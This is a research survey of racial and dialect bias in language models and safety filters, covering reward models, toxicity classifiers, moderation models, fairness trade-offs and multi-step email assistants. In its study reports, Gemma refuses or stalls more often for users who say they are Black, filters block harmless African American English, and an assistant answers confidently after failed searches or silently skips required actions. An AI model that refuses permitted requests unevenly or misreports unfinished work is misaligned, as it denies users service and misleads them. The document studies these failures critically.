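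Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in preference training. Few of the prompts in that training are in AAE, so a chatbot might not learn the reward model's errors on them. A preference for SAE replies could spread more easily, because every reply is written in some variety of English and training can reward formal wording on any subject.

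Ryan and colleagues also measured how later training affects accuracy on different varieties of English, though not on AAE. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke US, Indian or Nigerian English, and a language model had to guess the word from the transcript. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

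Before finetuning or preference training, Llama 2 correctly guessed about 5% of the words and Mistral about 8%, with almost no gap between varieties of English. Finetuning on example answers raised one version of Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points on US English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models, the largest gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Preference training changed accuracy much less, though it significantly raised one model's accuracy on US English.

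Finetuning therefore improved the models for every group, and speakers of US English gained the most. The gap was small beforehand, but a model that gets 8% of the answers right has almost no room to show a gap, so the base models may not have understood the varieties equally well. Finetuning may have exposed differences from pretraining by teaching the models to play the game. The transcripts also came from different conversations, so some groups' hints could have been harder to follow.

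Preference training sometimes uses a model's choices instead of people's. Three of the four chatbots in the study learned from choices made by GPT-4. If GPT-4 is biased against a dialect, a chatbot trained on its choices can learn that bias even if no human rater expressed it.

### Why overt and covert bias diverge

Haq and Saldías suggest that later training suppresses a model's reactions to stated race but leaves its reactions to dialect intact, which would explain why Hofmann and colleagues found opposite reactions to the two. This is plausible because raters compare two replies to the same prompt. A rater can reject a reply that calls Black people lazy, but unequal treatment of AAE and SAE appears only when someone compares replies to different prompts.

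Developers can find and correct bias against Black names more easily than bias against African American English. Auditors test for both by comparing prompts. To test names, a program can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in thousands of résumés, and a developer can then train the model until the scores match. Changing the dialect means rewriting the whole text, which may also change its meaning or formality.

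Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, give the best-known evidence that models can pass direct tests and fail indirect ones. When a question about social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write "black" or "white" after each. They scored the answers as follows:

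bias = share of the "black" words that are negative + share of the "white" words that are positive − 1

Random answers score about 0 on average, and the maximum score is 1. In one example, GPT-4 scored 1 by putting "black" after all eight negative words, such as "agony" and "horrible", and "white" after all eight positive ones.

In a second test, GPT-4 invented profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. It was less biased when it judged one candidate at a time. Across the eight models, decisions were less biased than word associations. In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4's first answer could have influenced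 its second.

The pattern seems to persist in newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used the same kind of word test in medical settings and found an average score of 0.38 across all categories and 0.61 for race.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show what later training did, because the models in both studies had already had it. "Black" is also the name of a color that English speakers associate with mourning and evil. Bai and colleagues found much weaker associations when they used names instead, and none with Asian or Hispanic names.

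### The same model before and after

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B after pretraining alone with the version that had also had the later training. They asked direct questions, such as whether the model agreed that black is related to a revolver. They also tested it indirectly, by asking it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

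Later training cut biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to the indirect questions from 64.1% to 91.4%. Answering the indirect questions at random would give 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words "black" and "white", the trained model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly the other way.

Sun and colleagues propose that the trained model interprets "black" in a word list as a color, so what it learned about avoiding racism doesn't apply. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the model's hidden states for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a word referred to race or color. States from the trained model made "color" more likely, while states from the base model favored neither answer by much.

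Replacing the hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Finetuning the model to treat the words as racial terms lowered the rate further, to 42.4%. The finetuning result is harder to interpret because some of the example answers discussed workplace discrimination, and that alone could have made the model more careful.

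The study supports the idea that later training corrects bias mainly where race is easy to recognize. It provides much weaker evidence that such training makes models more prejudiced against Black people. Pairing "black" with "agony" isn't a judgment about anyone if the model is using "black" as a color, and the test with names found no bias against Black people. The effect on direct questions also depended on the model, since the trained 8B version still gave biased answers to 61.1% of them.

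Sun and colleagues didn't test African American English (AAE), where bias may work differently. "Black" can mean a race or a color, but a sentence with a habitual "be" doesn't have that ambiguity, so confusion with a color can't explain harsh judgments of AAE.

### Telling the explanations apart

The split between stated race and dialect has at least two other possible explanations. Preference training may add bias against AAE because raters dislike it. Or the tests may measure different things, since questions about African Americans measure opinions of a group, while questions about a tweet measure judgments of informal writing. A model could answer the two differently without any later training.

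Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that later training teaches models to state unbiased answers but leaves biased associations in place. Their article is a commentary with no new experiment. They ask developers for access to the versions of a model saved after each stage of training, which would settle the question because researchers could run the same tests on every version and look for the patterns in the table.

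| Explanation | Bias when race is stated | Bias against AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Later training corrects only visible bias | Falls during later training | Stays about the same |
| Raters' dislike of AAE enters the model | May or may not fall | Grows during preference training |
| The tests measure different things | Already differs from the dialect result in the base model | Already present, and similar for informal SAE |

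More than one explanation could be true. Researchers can run this test without waiting for the large companies, because the public release of Olmo 3 includes its intermediate versions. They would need to test finetuning on example answers separately from preference training, since Ryan and colleagues found that the finetuning had the larger effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared only the versions from the start and end of this process.

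A second experiment could test whether dialect bias persists because nobody targets it. Developers would add pairs of AAE and SAE prompts to preference training and reward the model for treating them equally. If dialect bias then fell as easily as bias based on names, neglect would be a good explanation. Without these pairs, current reward models probably wouldn't correct dialect bias from pretraining, because the dialect preferences Yang found in them are inconsistent.

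### Whether a chatbot should reply in AAE

A chatbot that understands AAE doesn't have to write it. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described the frustration of having to switch to SAE before a system would work properly. A chatbot that understood AAE better would solve that problem even if it always replied in SAE.

In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues asked AAE speakers what they thought of chatbots that used the dialect. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrote the chatbot's side of 100 conversations with a low, medium or high amount of AAE. Twelve university students who regularly used AAE rated the results. They gave the SAE version the best scores on every measure, by an especially wide margin for trustworthiness and for fit with the chatbot's role, such as doctor or teacher.

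The more AAE a chatbot used, the worse it generally did. The versions with the most AAE averaged over three respelled pronunciations per turn, which Finch and colleagues think made them seem exaggerated and offensive. The students noted that most of the chatbots sounded like a young man, although the prompt described a middle-aged woman. They may therefore have been rejecting bad imitations, and better AAE could get better ratings.

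The results changed when the chatbot spoke. Eight students preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and the highest-rated combination was that voice reading SAE text. A small amount of AAE in the text also improved ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener, compared with a standard voice reading SAE.

The few raters were all students from one university. They judged finished conversations between a chatbot and someone else. The researchers converted only the chatbot's turns to AAE, so the user in those conversations still wrote in SAE. A person who writes in AAE and gets an answer in the same dialect might react differently.

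Given the study's results, a reward model that favors SAE replies may match what many AAE speakers want, so that preference isn't clearly a harm. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody benefits when a reward model ranks a made-up PIN above a refusal. SAE also makes more sense as a default than as a rule. Someone who writes a text message to a cousin in AAE and asks a chatbot to shorten it probably wants it back in AAE.

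## Safety filters, refusals and the limits on equal error rates

A chatbot that understands a question may still refuse to answer it because a safety filter has classified the question or the planned reply as harmful. A filter can mistakenly block something harmless (a *false alarm*) or let something harmful through (a *miss*). Studies from 2019 onward have found more false alarms on African American English (AAE) than on other English. Much of the difference comes from mislabeled training examples, which developers can correct. Some of it could follow from a mathematical limit on how equal error rates can be, though that limit doesn't apply to most of what a chatbot does.

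### Chatbots that blocked words

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes how chatbots used such lists in 2017. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations, and within 24 hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Other developers were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used a word list.

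A public program for Twitter bots, called wordfilter, discarded a message if a listed string of letters appeared anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are also a slur, so blocking the slur also blocked the country's name. The program's creator was willing to lose words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to keep slurs from getting through.

These filters harmed users who raised the subject of race. Someone whose family came from Pakistan couldn't have an ordinary conversation about it. A bot could also respond to a word on the filter's list by warning the user to drop the subject, so a user describing a racist insult would get the same warning as a user making one. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) cites a report that Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, could discuss Christianity but not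 Islam.

A word list also can't catch an offensive reply made of ordinary words. Schlesinger and colleagues told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that draws on First Nations music, and asked what it thought. Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. This is one conversation, and the paper doesn't measure how often such replies occurred.

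### How a toxicity classifier decides

A toxicity classifier scores each message instead of checking it against a list. Developers collect messages, have raters label each one as harmful or harmless, and train a model to predict the labels. The model can be as simple as the logistic regression that OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's corpus. If raters labeled most messages containing "ass" as harmful, the word gets a positive weight and raises the score of every later message that contains it.

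*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers of the dialect don't consider the second sentence toxic.

Whoever uses the classifier then sets a threshold, and the filter flags every message that scores above it. With a threshold of 70%, Perspective would flag the second sentence. A threshold of 96% would let it through, along with every insult that scores below 96%. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026) point out that making a filter less sensitive so that it flags a dialect less often also leaves the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse. If the classifier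 scores a harmless sentence higher than a real insult, no threshold can clear the sentence and still flag the insult.

### Raters who misread the dialect

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that many researchers used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. In both, tweets that the 2016 dialect classifier rated as more likely to be AAE were also more likely to be labeled as harmful. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger one.

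The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied its most common harmful label.

| Training collection | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A classification counted as an error only if it disagreed with the crowdworkers' label. If a crowdworker had called a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the result counted as correct, so the real false alarm rates on AAE were probably higher. The second classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets. It cleared 30.5% of those that crowdworkers had labeled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

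Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets. The first classifier rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. When the researchers instead grouped tweets by the race users had reported in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. This gap is smaller, presumably because many Black users often tweet in Standard American English (SAE).

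In the same 2019 study, alerting raters to dialect made them less likely to mark AAE tweets as offensive. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets under different instructions. In 42.5% of their answers about AAE tweets, workers given no information about dialect said the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when workers were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

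Some raters' judgments reflect their beliefs as well as unfamiliarity with AAE. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black text toxic. On anti-Black text, Perspective's scores matched those raters' judgments better than other raters' judgments.

Better labels alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. One possible reason is how developers choose the tweets. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from an online list of hate speech, and some of those terms are common in AAE. The resulting training data would contain plenty of AAE with slurs or swearing but little AAE without them.

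### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber checked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues had used. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the 2016 dialect model had rated as at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned. The table shows how often the classifiers applied some of their labels.

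| Label and dataset | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (25,000 tweets) | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Hate speech (25,000 tweets) | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (92,000 tweets) | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Hate speech (92,000 tweets) | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Harassment (20,000 tweets) | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Sexism (6,900 tweets, labeled by activists) | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Nine of the 11 negative labels in the five datasets went more often to Black-aligned tweets. The dataset labeled by activists had about as large a ratio between groups as the others, so choosing raters who care about discrimination did not prevent the disparity. Nearly half the crowdworkers for the largest dataset were in Venezuela, and nobody had checked how well they understood American dialects.

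Differences in vocabulary explain part of the gap. A slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed appeared 15 times as often in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, the rates for "offensive" in the first dataset were much closer (41.8% and 34.7%). The classifier now labeled white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often (64.5% compared with 57.8%), which is reasonable because the word is more likely to be an insult when a white person uses it.

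Nobody had labeled the test tweets, so the study can't rule out that one set contained more abuse than the other. Sap and colleagues had to assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. They noted that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing and insults.

### What detoxifying a model did to its AAE

Developers have also used toxicity labels to change what a language model writes. Xu and colleagues applied four such methods to a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. One method trained the model further on comments labeled nontoxic. Two others adjusted each prediction to steer the model away from text that a second model had learned to treat as toxic. In the fourth, the model generated ten continuations, and only the one a classifier scored as least toxic was kept.

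All four methods made the output less toxic, but those that changed the model's predictions also made it worse at predicting harmless text, especially in AAE. Before detoxification, perplexity on AAE tweets was about three times that on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. As the researchers strengthened one method, GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. The gap in average loss grew from about 1.1 (ln 3) to about 6.0 (ln 400). The ratio of almost 400 came from an extreme setting, and the researchers used a much weaker one for their main comparisons.

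They also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those from ordinary GPT-2. Every detoxified model strayed from the topic more after an AAE opening than after a white-aligned one. One AAE tweet began with the writer confronting a man for disrespecting a woman, and a detoxified model continued with a remark about being from Michigan. The crowdworkers may not have known AAE well, so their ratings of style are less reliable than their ratings of topic.

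Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the toxicity labels. If a dataset marks AAE as toxic too often, any method that steers a model away from toxic text will also steer it away from AAE, and stronger steering makes the problem worse. Toxicity filters applied to a training corpus have the same weakness.

Today's chatbots mostly learn safe behavior through finetuning and preference training, so the GPT-2 results are weak evidence about them. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on questions in AAE. The uncensored version was about as accurate, but its explanations were even simpler than the standard model's, scoring 11% higher for readability. Safety training is therefore unlikely to have made the explanations simple. However, the comparison included only AAE questions, and the uncensored version may write more simply for everyone.

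### Moderation models in 2026

Perspective is deprecated, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether four of these moderation models can tell a reclaimed slur from an insult.

The four filters reach their decisions in different ways. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy in its prompt and gives the probability that a message violates it. The audit counted 0.5 or more as a violation. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation scores a message for each category of harm, but its documentation doesn't specify the cutoff. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a message safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazards. The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard labels a message harmful or not, without giving a category.

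Chance and Chang tested eight models, including GPT-4o and three other general-purpose models, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. For each post, at least five people from the community concerned had judged whether the slur was used in a reclaimed sense. None of the models reliably matched these judgments, and all eight did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

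Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. The human judges assumed that the author belonged to the group, while a system such as Llama Guard receives only the post. The audit also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as judging the slur derogatory, although something else in the post could have triggered it. A platform that knows nothing about the author has the same difficulty interpreting the post, so Chance and Chang are measuring a real problem, even if better analysis of the text can't fully solve it.

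Other recent audits suggest that moderation models still depend heavily on vocabulary. Stranisci and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on sentences from the web. All three agreed with the C4 list of sexual words more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard 3. The study's annotators, who also reviewed the corpus filters' decisions, would have kept 91.3% of the sentences these models flagged.

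Sabadin and colleagues compared five open systems with native speakers in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual speaker at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. They also warn against counting only false alarms, because a filter that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it. Its false alarm rate is then low, but speakers are still exposed to abuse. An audit of how filters handle African American English (AAE) therefore also needs to measure how many harmful messages they miss.

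These three audits are good evidence that current filters misread slurs and sensitive words. They don't show how often those filters flag ordinary AAE grammar, because none of them compared harmless AAE sentences with SAE versions.

### When users say they are Black

A chatbot can also refuse without a separate filter. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had already found that models withheld information more often from users described as less educated or foreign. Haq and Saldías found the difference in refusals between stated race and dialect in more than 24,000 replies by Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked the models for a one-sentence response.

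Each opening appeared under six conditions. In three, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, he gave no identity and wrote the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English throughout.

Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the task 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals, such as "I cannot". The rest were "soft refusals", in which it avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The table shows the soft refusals, with percentages of about 2,200 replies per condition.

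| Condition | Soft refusals | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Black identity stated | 630 | 29% |
| White or Singaporean identity stated (two conditions combined) | 848 | 19% |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in SAE, no identity stated | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Gemma served users worst when they said they were Black. Allowing for differences between the prompts, the researchers estimate that users saying they were Black rather than white raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. But introducing oneself at all seems to have mattered more than race. The introduction mentioned an irrelevant job and included "I need help with this", which may have made the unfinished sentence that followed look like a mistake. Asking for the rest of the sentence would then be a reasonable reply, but this doesn't explain why Black users got that reply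 more often.

Prompts in African American English drew far fewer refusals than prompts that stated the user was Black, but slightly more than prompts in Standard American English with no stated identity. Stating an identity therefore affected refusals more than dialect did. A chatbot that remembers personal details could repeat this problem in every later conversation once a user has mentioned their race, although the experiment tested only single exchanges.

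The content of the replies differed too. An automated classifier scored how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Replies to users who stated an identity were softened more. When the sentence was about former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., users who said they were Black or Singaporean mostly got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while those who wrote in AAE or Singlish learned that he had been convicted and had served time in prison.

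On average, these differences are small. A stated Black identity lowered the negativity score by 0.005 compared with a stated white identity, and AAE raised it by 0.006 compared with SAE. Haq and Saldías worry that people who write in dialect see harsher content. In the Jackson example, however, the blunter answer was more useful, so the user who stated an identity got worse service. The AAE and SAE instructions also differed in more than dialect.

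### Why error rates can conflict

People can measure in several ways whether a filter treats groups equally. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful messages that it doesn't flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If two groups send harmful messages at different rates, an imperfect filter generally can't equalize all three measures across the groups.

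*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed this for software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The argument uses only counting. Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's messages that are harmful; FPR is the false alarm rate, FNR is the miss rate and PPV is precision.

- The filter correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all messages.
- These make up a share PPV of everything it flags, so it flags p × (1 − FNR) / PPV in total.
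- A share 1 − PPV of the flagged messages are harmless. Dividing them by all harmless messages, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, and if it does, the false alarm rate must differ too. Suppose each group sends 10,000 messages, precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2.

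| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 200 | 100 |
| All harmless messages | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The filter is about twice as likely to block an innocent message from group A as one from group B, although its flags are equally reliable for both groups. A developer who wants equal false alarm rates has to give up something else. Lowering group A's false alarm rate to 1.1% while keeping precision at 80% would raise its miss rate from 20% to 62%. Raising group B's false alarm rate to 2.2% without changing its miss rate would lower its precision to about 65%.

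*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, before a threshold is set. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that a score of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a 30% chance of harm in both groups. The second is that harmful cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmless cases do.

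Call those two averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the scores are never wrong. All three conditions can therefore hold only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases.

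### When biased labels set the base rate

The formula takes the base rates as given. For toxicity, those rates come from labels by the same kind of raters who misread AAE, so labeling errors may cause part of the conflict.

Suppose that 5% of messages are harmful in both groups, but raters also mark 500 of group A's 9,500 harmless messages as harmful because they misread the dialect. The base rate in the labels is then 10% for group A and 5% for group B, as in the table above. A developer who measures the filter against these labels finds false alarm rates of 2.2% and 1.1% and may conclude that the gap is mathematically unavoidable.

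The true gap is larger. If the filter flags mislabeled messages as often as harmful ones, it catches 400 harmful messages and 400 that raters misread. Adding the 200 false alarms already counted gives 600 harmless messages flagged out of 9,500, or 6.3%. The rate for group B is still 1.1%. Correcting the labels would reveal this gap and show that the base rates are equal, so the theorem would no longer prevent equal error rates.

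In the instruction experiment by Sap and colleagues, telling annotators the dialect lowered the share of "offensive to someone" answers by more than nine percentage points, which suggests that such errors are common enough to matter. But no experiment has established the true base rates, and offensiveness depends partly on the reader. On a particular platform, one group may in fact send more harmful messages than another, in which case the conflict would be real.

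Chouldechova raises a similar problem with crime data. In the Florida records she studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. But the records include only offenses that came to the authorities' attention, and the police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

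The composition of a dataset can also create a difference in false alarm rates. If precision and miss rates are equal for two groups, the ratio of their false alarm rates equals the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's tweets that are offensive. In the smaller collection, the false alarm rates were 46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for white-aligned tweets, a factor of 5.1. If 50% of white-aligned tweets were offensive, about 84% of AAE tweets would have to be offensive for base rates alone to explain that gap. That is possible in this collection, where raters called 77% of all tweets offensive, but the collection began with a search for slurs and doesn't represent how people normally write.

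### Chatbot tasks without this conflict

The theorem concerns predictions about whether a person or message belongs to a category. It can apply when a chatbot moderates a forum, screens job applicants for likely success or estimates the risk that a tenant won't pay. In those cases too, records of past success or failure may be biased, so a developer should check the base rates before accepting a trade-off.

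The theorem doesn't apply when a chatbot answers a question. Whether a jacket is machine washable doesn't depend on who asks, and giving one shopper a correct answer doesn't require giving another a wrong one. The same is true of solving a math problem, explaining a diagnosis or using a respectful tone. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from improving accuracy on AAE without lowering it on SAE.

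It also does not justify different decisions about the same request. A request for a partner's phone PIN is equally harmful in AAE and SAE. A set of matched pairs therefore has the same base rate in both dialects, and a filter can make the same decision on both versions of every request. False alarm rates may still differ between groups of real users, because the groups may ask about different subjects and some subjects are harder to classify.

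## How small errors combine into one biased answer

Most gaps that researchers have measured at a single stage are only a few percentage points, but a chatbot's answer depends on several stages, so the combined gap can be much larger than the gap at any one stage. How much larger depends on whether the same messages fail at more than one stage.

### Three steps at 97% and 94%

In an illustrative example, a chatbot has to interpret a question, find the right document and write a correct answer from it. Each step succeeds 97% of the time for one group of users and 94% of the time for another. If failures at different steps are independent, multiplying the three rates gives the chance that all three steps succeed, which is 91.3% (0.97³) for the first group and 83.1% (0.94³) for the second.

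A gap of 3 percentage points at each step grows to 8.2 points by the end, and the second group gets a bad answer nearly twice as often (16.9% compared with 8.7%). Longer tasks widen the gap further.

| Steps | First group succeeds | Second group succeeds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 94.0% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 73.7% | 53.9% | 19.9 |
| 20 | 54.4% | 29.0% | 25.4 |
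| 50 | 21.8% | 4.5% | 17.3 |

With these rates the gap peaks at about 23 steps. After that it narrows, because most tasks fail for everyone.

Real failures are rarely independent. The dropped "is" in "This jacket machine washable?" could confuse both the product search and the model that writes the reply. If exactly the same messages failed at every step, the whole chain would fail 3% and 6% of the time, and the gap would stay at 3 points. If no message failed at more than one step, the chain would fail 9% and 18% of the time, a gap of 9 points. Assuming independence gives a gap near the top of that range, so multiplying the success rates will often overstate the gap.

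When failures overlap, an average can also hide very poor results for some messages. Suppose 90% of the second group's messages have a 97% chance of success at each step, the same as the first group's, while the other 10% are dense with dialect and have only a 67% chance. The average per step is still 94%. Over three steps, the group's success rate is 85.1%, slightly better than if failures were independent, but the messages in dense dialect get a good answer only 30% of the time. If the same people write most of those messages, the chatbot is close to useless for them.

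If an auditor measures each step's success rate only on the messages that got through the earlier steps, the product of those rates is exactly the success rate of the whole chain, whether or not the steps fail independently. The gaps reported for tokenizers, exam questions and safety filters can't be meaningfully multiplied this way, because they come from different models and texts, and because an accuracy score already includes the tokenizer's effects.

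### Where an email assistant goes wrong

*Lost in the Request* comes closest to measuring each step in a chain. It tested assistants that search a user's email or act on it, and reworded each request while keeping the task the same. The rewordings included four varieties of English but not African American English (AAE), so the study is evidence about how dialect affects a multi-stage system, but only indirect evidence about AAE speakers.

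The main model was GPT-5.6 Terra. In the first test, a search program picked five emails from an archive and the model answered a question from them. In the second, the model used tools such as a calendar over several turns of conversation. In the third, it carried out single email tasks. The table shows how many points the score fell for each variety compared with the original request. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss. The columns aren't comparable because the three tests score success differently.

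| Request | Questions about emails | Conversations with tools | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

For the questions about emails, the researchers knew which email held the answer, so they could check whether the search had found it. Across the four varieties, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the rate of finding the right email fell by only 0.9 points. Search failures therefore account for less than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came later, when the model had the right email but still answered incorrectly.

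The researchers also read 118 wrong answers that the model gave despite having the right email. Overall, the model most often erred by adding content that the email didn't support, but misreading the request distinguished the errors caused by rewording. When the search missed the email, the model was far more likely to answer confidently than to say that the information wasn't there, so a user may not be able to tell a failed search from a misread question.

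Errors caused by chatter and by dialect need different fixes, though. Padding a request with chatter cut accuracy by 26 points when the assistant used keyword search, because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. A newer search program that had learned which words matter reduced that loss to 3 points, but the loss from dialect remained.

Rewording a question was more likely to spoil a correct answer when the question was harder. Changes of style, such as wordier or more indirect phrasing, spoiled 4.3% of previously correct answers to questions that took three or more steps of reasoning, compared with 1.6% for simple questions. The dialect versions spoiled more, up to 5.4% for questions that asked two things at once. This pattern would be expected if each extra step adds a chance to fail. But these figures count only the answers that got worse, so they include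 some ordinary instability.

Small losses on each turn add up quickly over a conversation. The test had 50 conversations with 194 user turns, or about four turns each, and a conversation succeeded only if the model took every required action and no wrong one. If all turns were independent and equally hard, a fall in conversation success from 52.7% to 38.0% for Indian English would mean that success on a single turn fell from about 85% to about 78%. The test also restored the correct history before every turn, so an early mistake couldn't affect later turns. A real assistant's history isn't corrected this way, so its errors could build up faster.

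Indirect requests, such as hinting at what one needs, lowered performance more than any dialect did, by 22.4 points in the conversations. With indirect and formal requests, the assistant mostly skipped required actions instead of taking wrong ones. On the email tasks, formal wording raised the share in which it used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. If dialect sometimes has the same effect, a user who writes in that dialect could get a fluent reply and find out much later that the work wasn't done.

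The dialect condition is a deliberate worst case, since few people use every possible dialect feature at once. Larger losses are still possible, because in the tests by Lin and colleagues, rewrites by AAE speakers caused larger losses than even the densest rule-based text. The results also depend on the model. In two of the tests, GPT-5.6 Terra had significant losses in six of eight dialect comparisons, GPT-5.4 mini in four and Kimi-K2.6 in none, although Terra had the highest success rate on the original wording. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the significant losses could be due to chance.

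### Old formulas and patient labels

A medical chatbot can repeat an outdated claim about race that it learned from old text, or it can change its advice because a patient's notes mention race. Kidney tests are the best-known example of the first problem. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and a common justification was the claim that Black people have more muscle.

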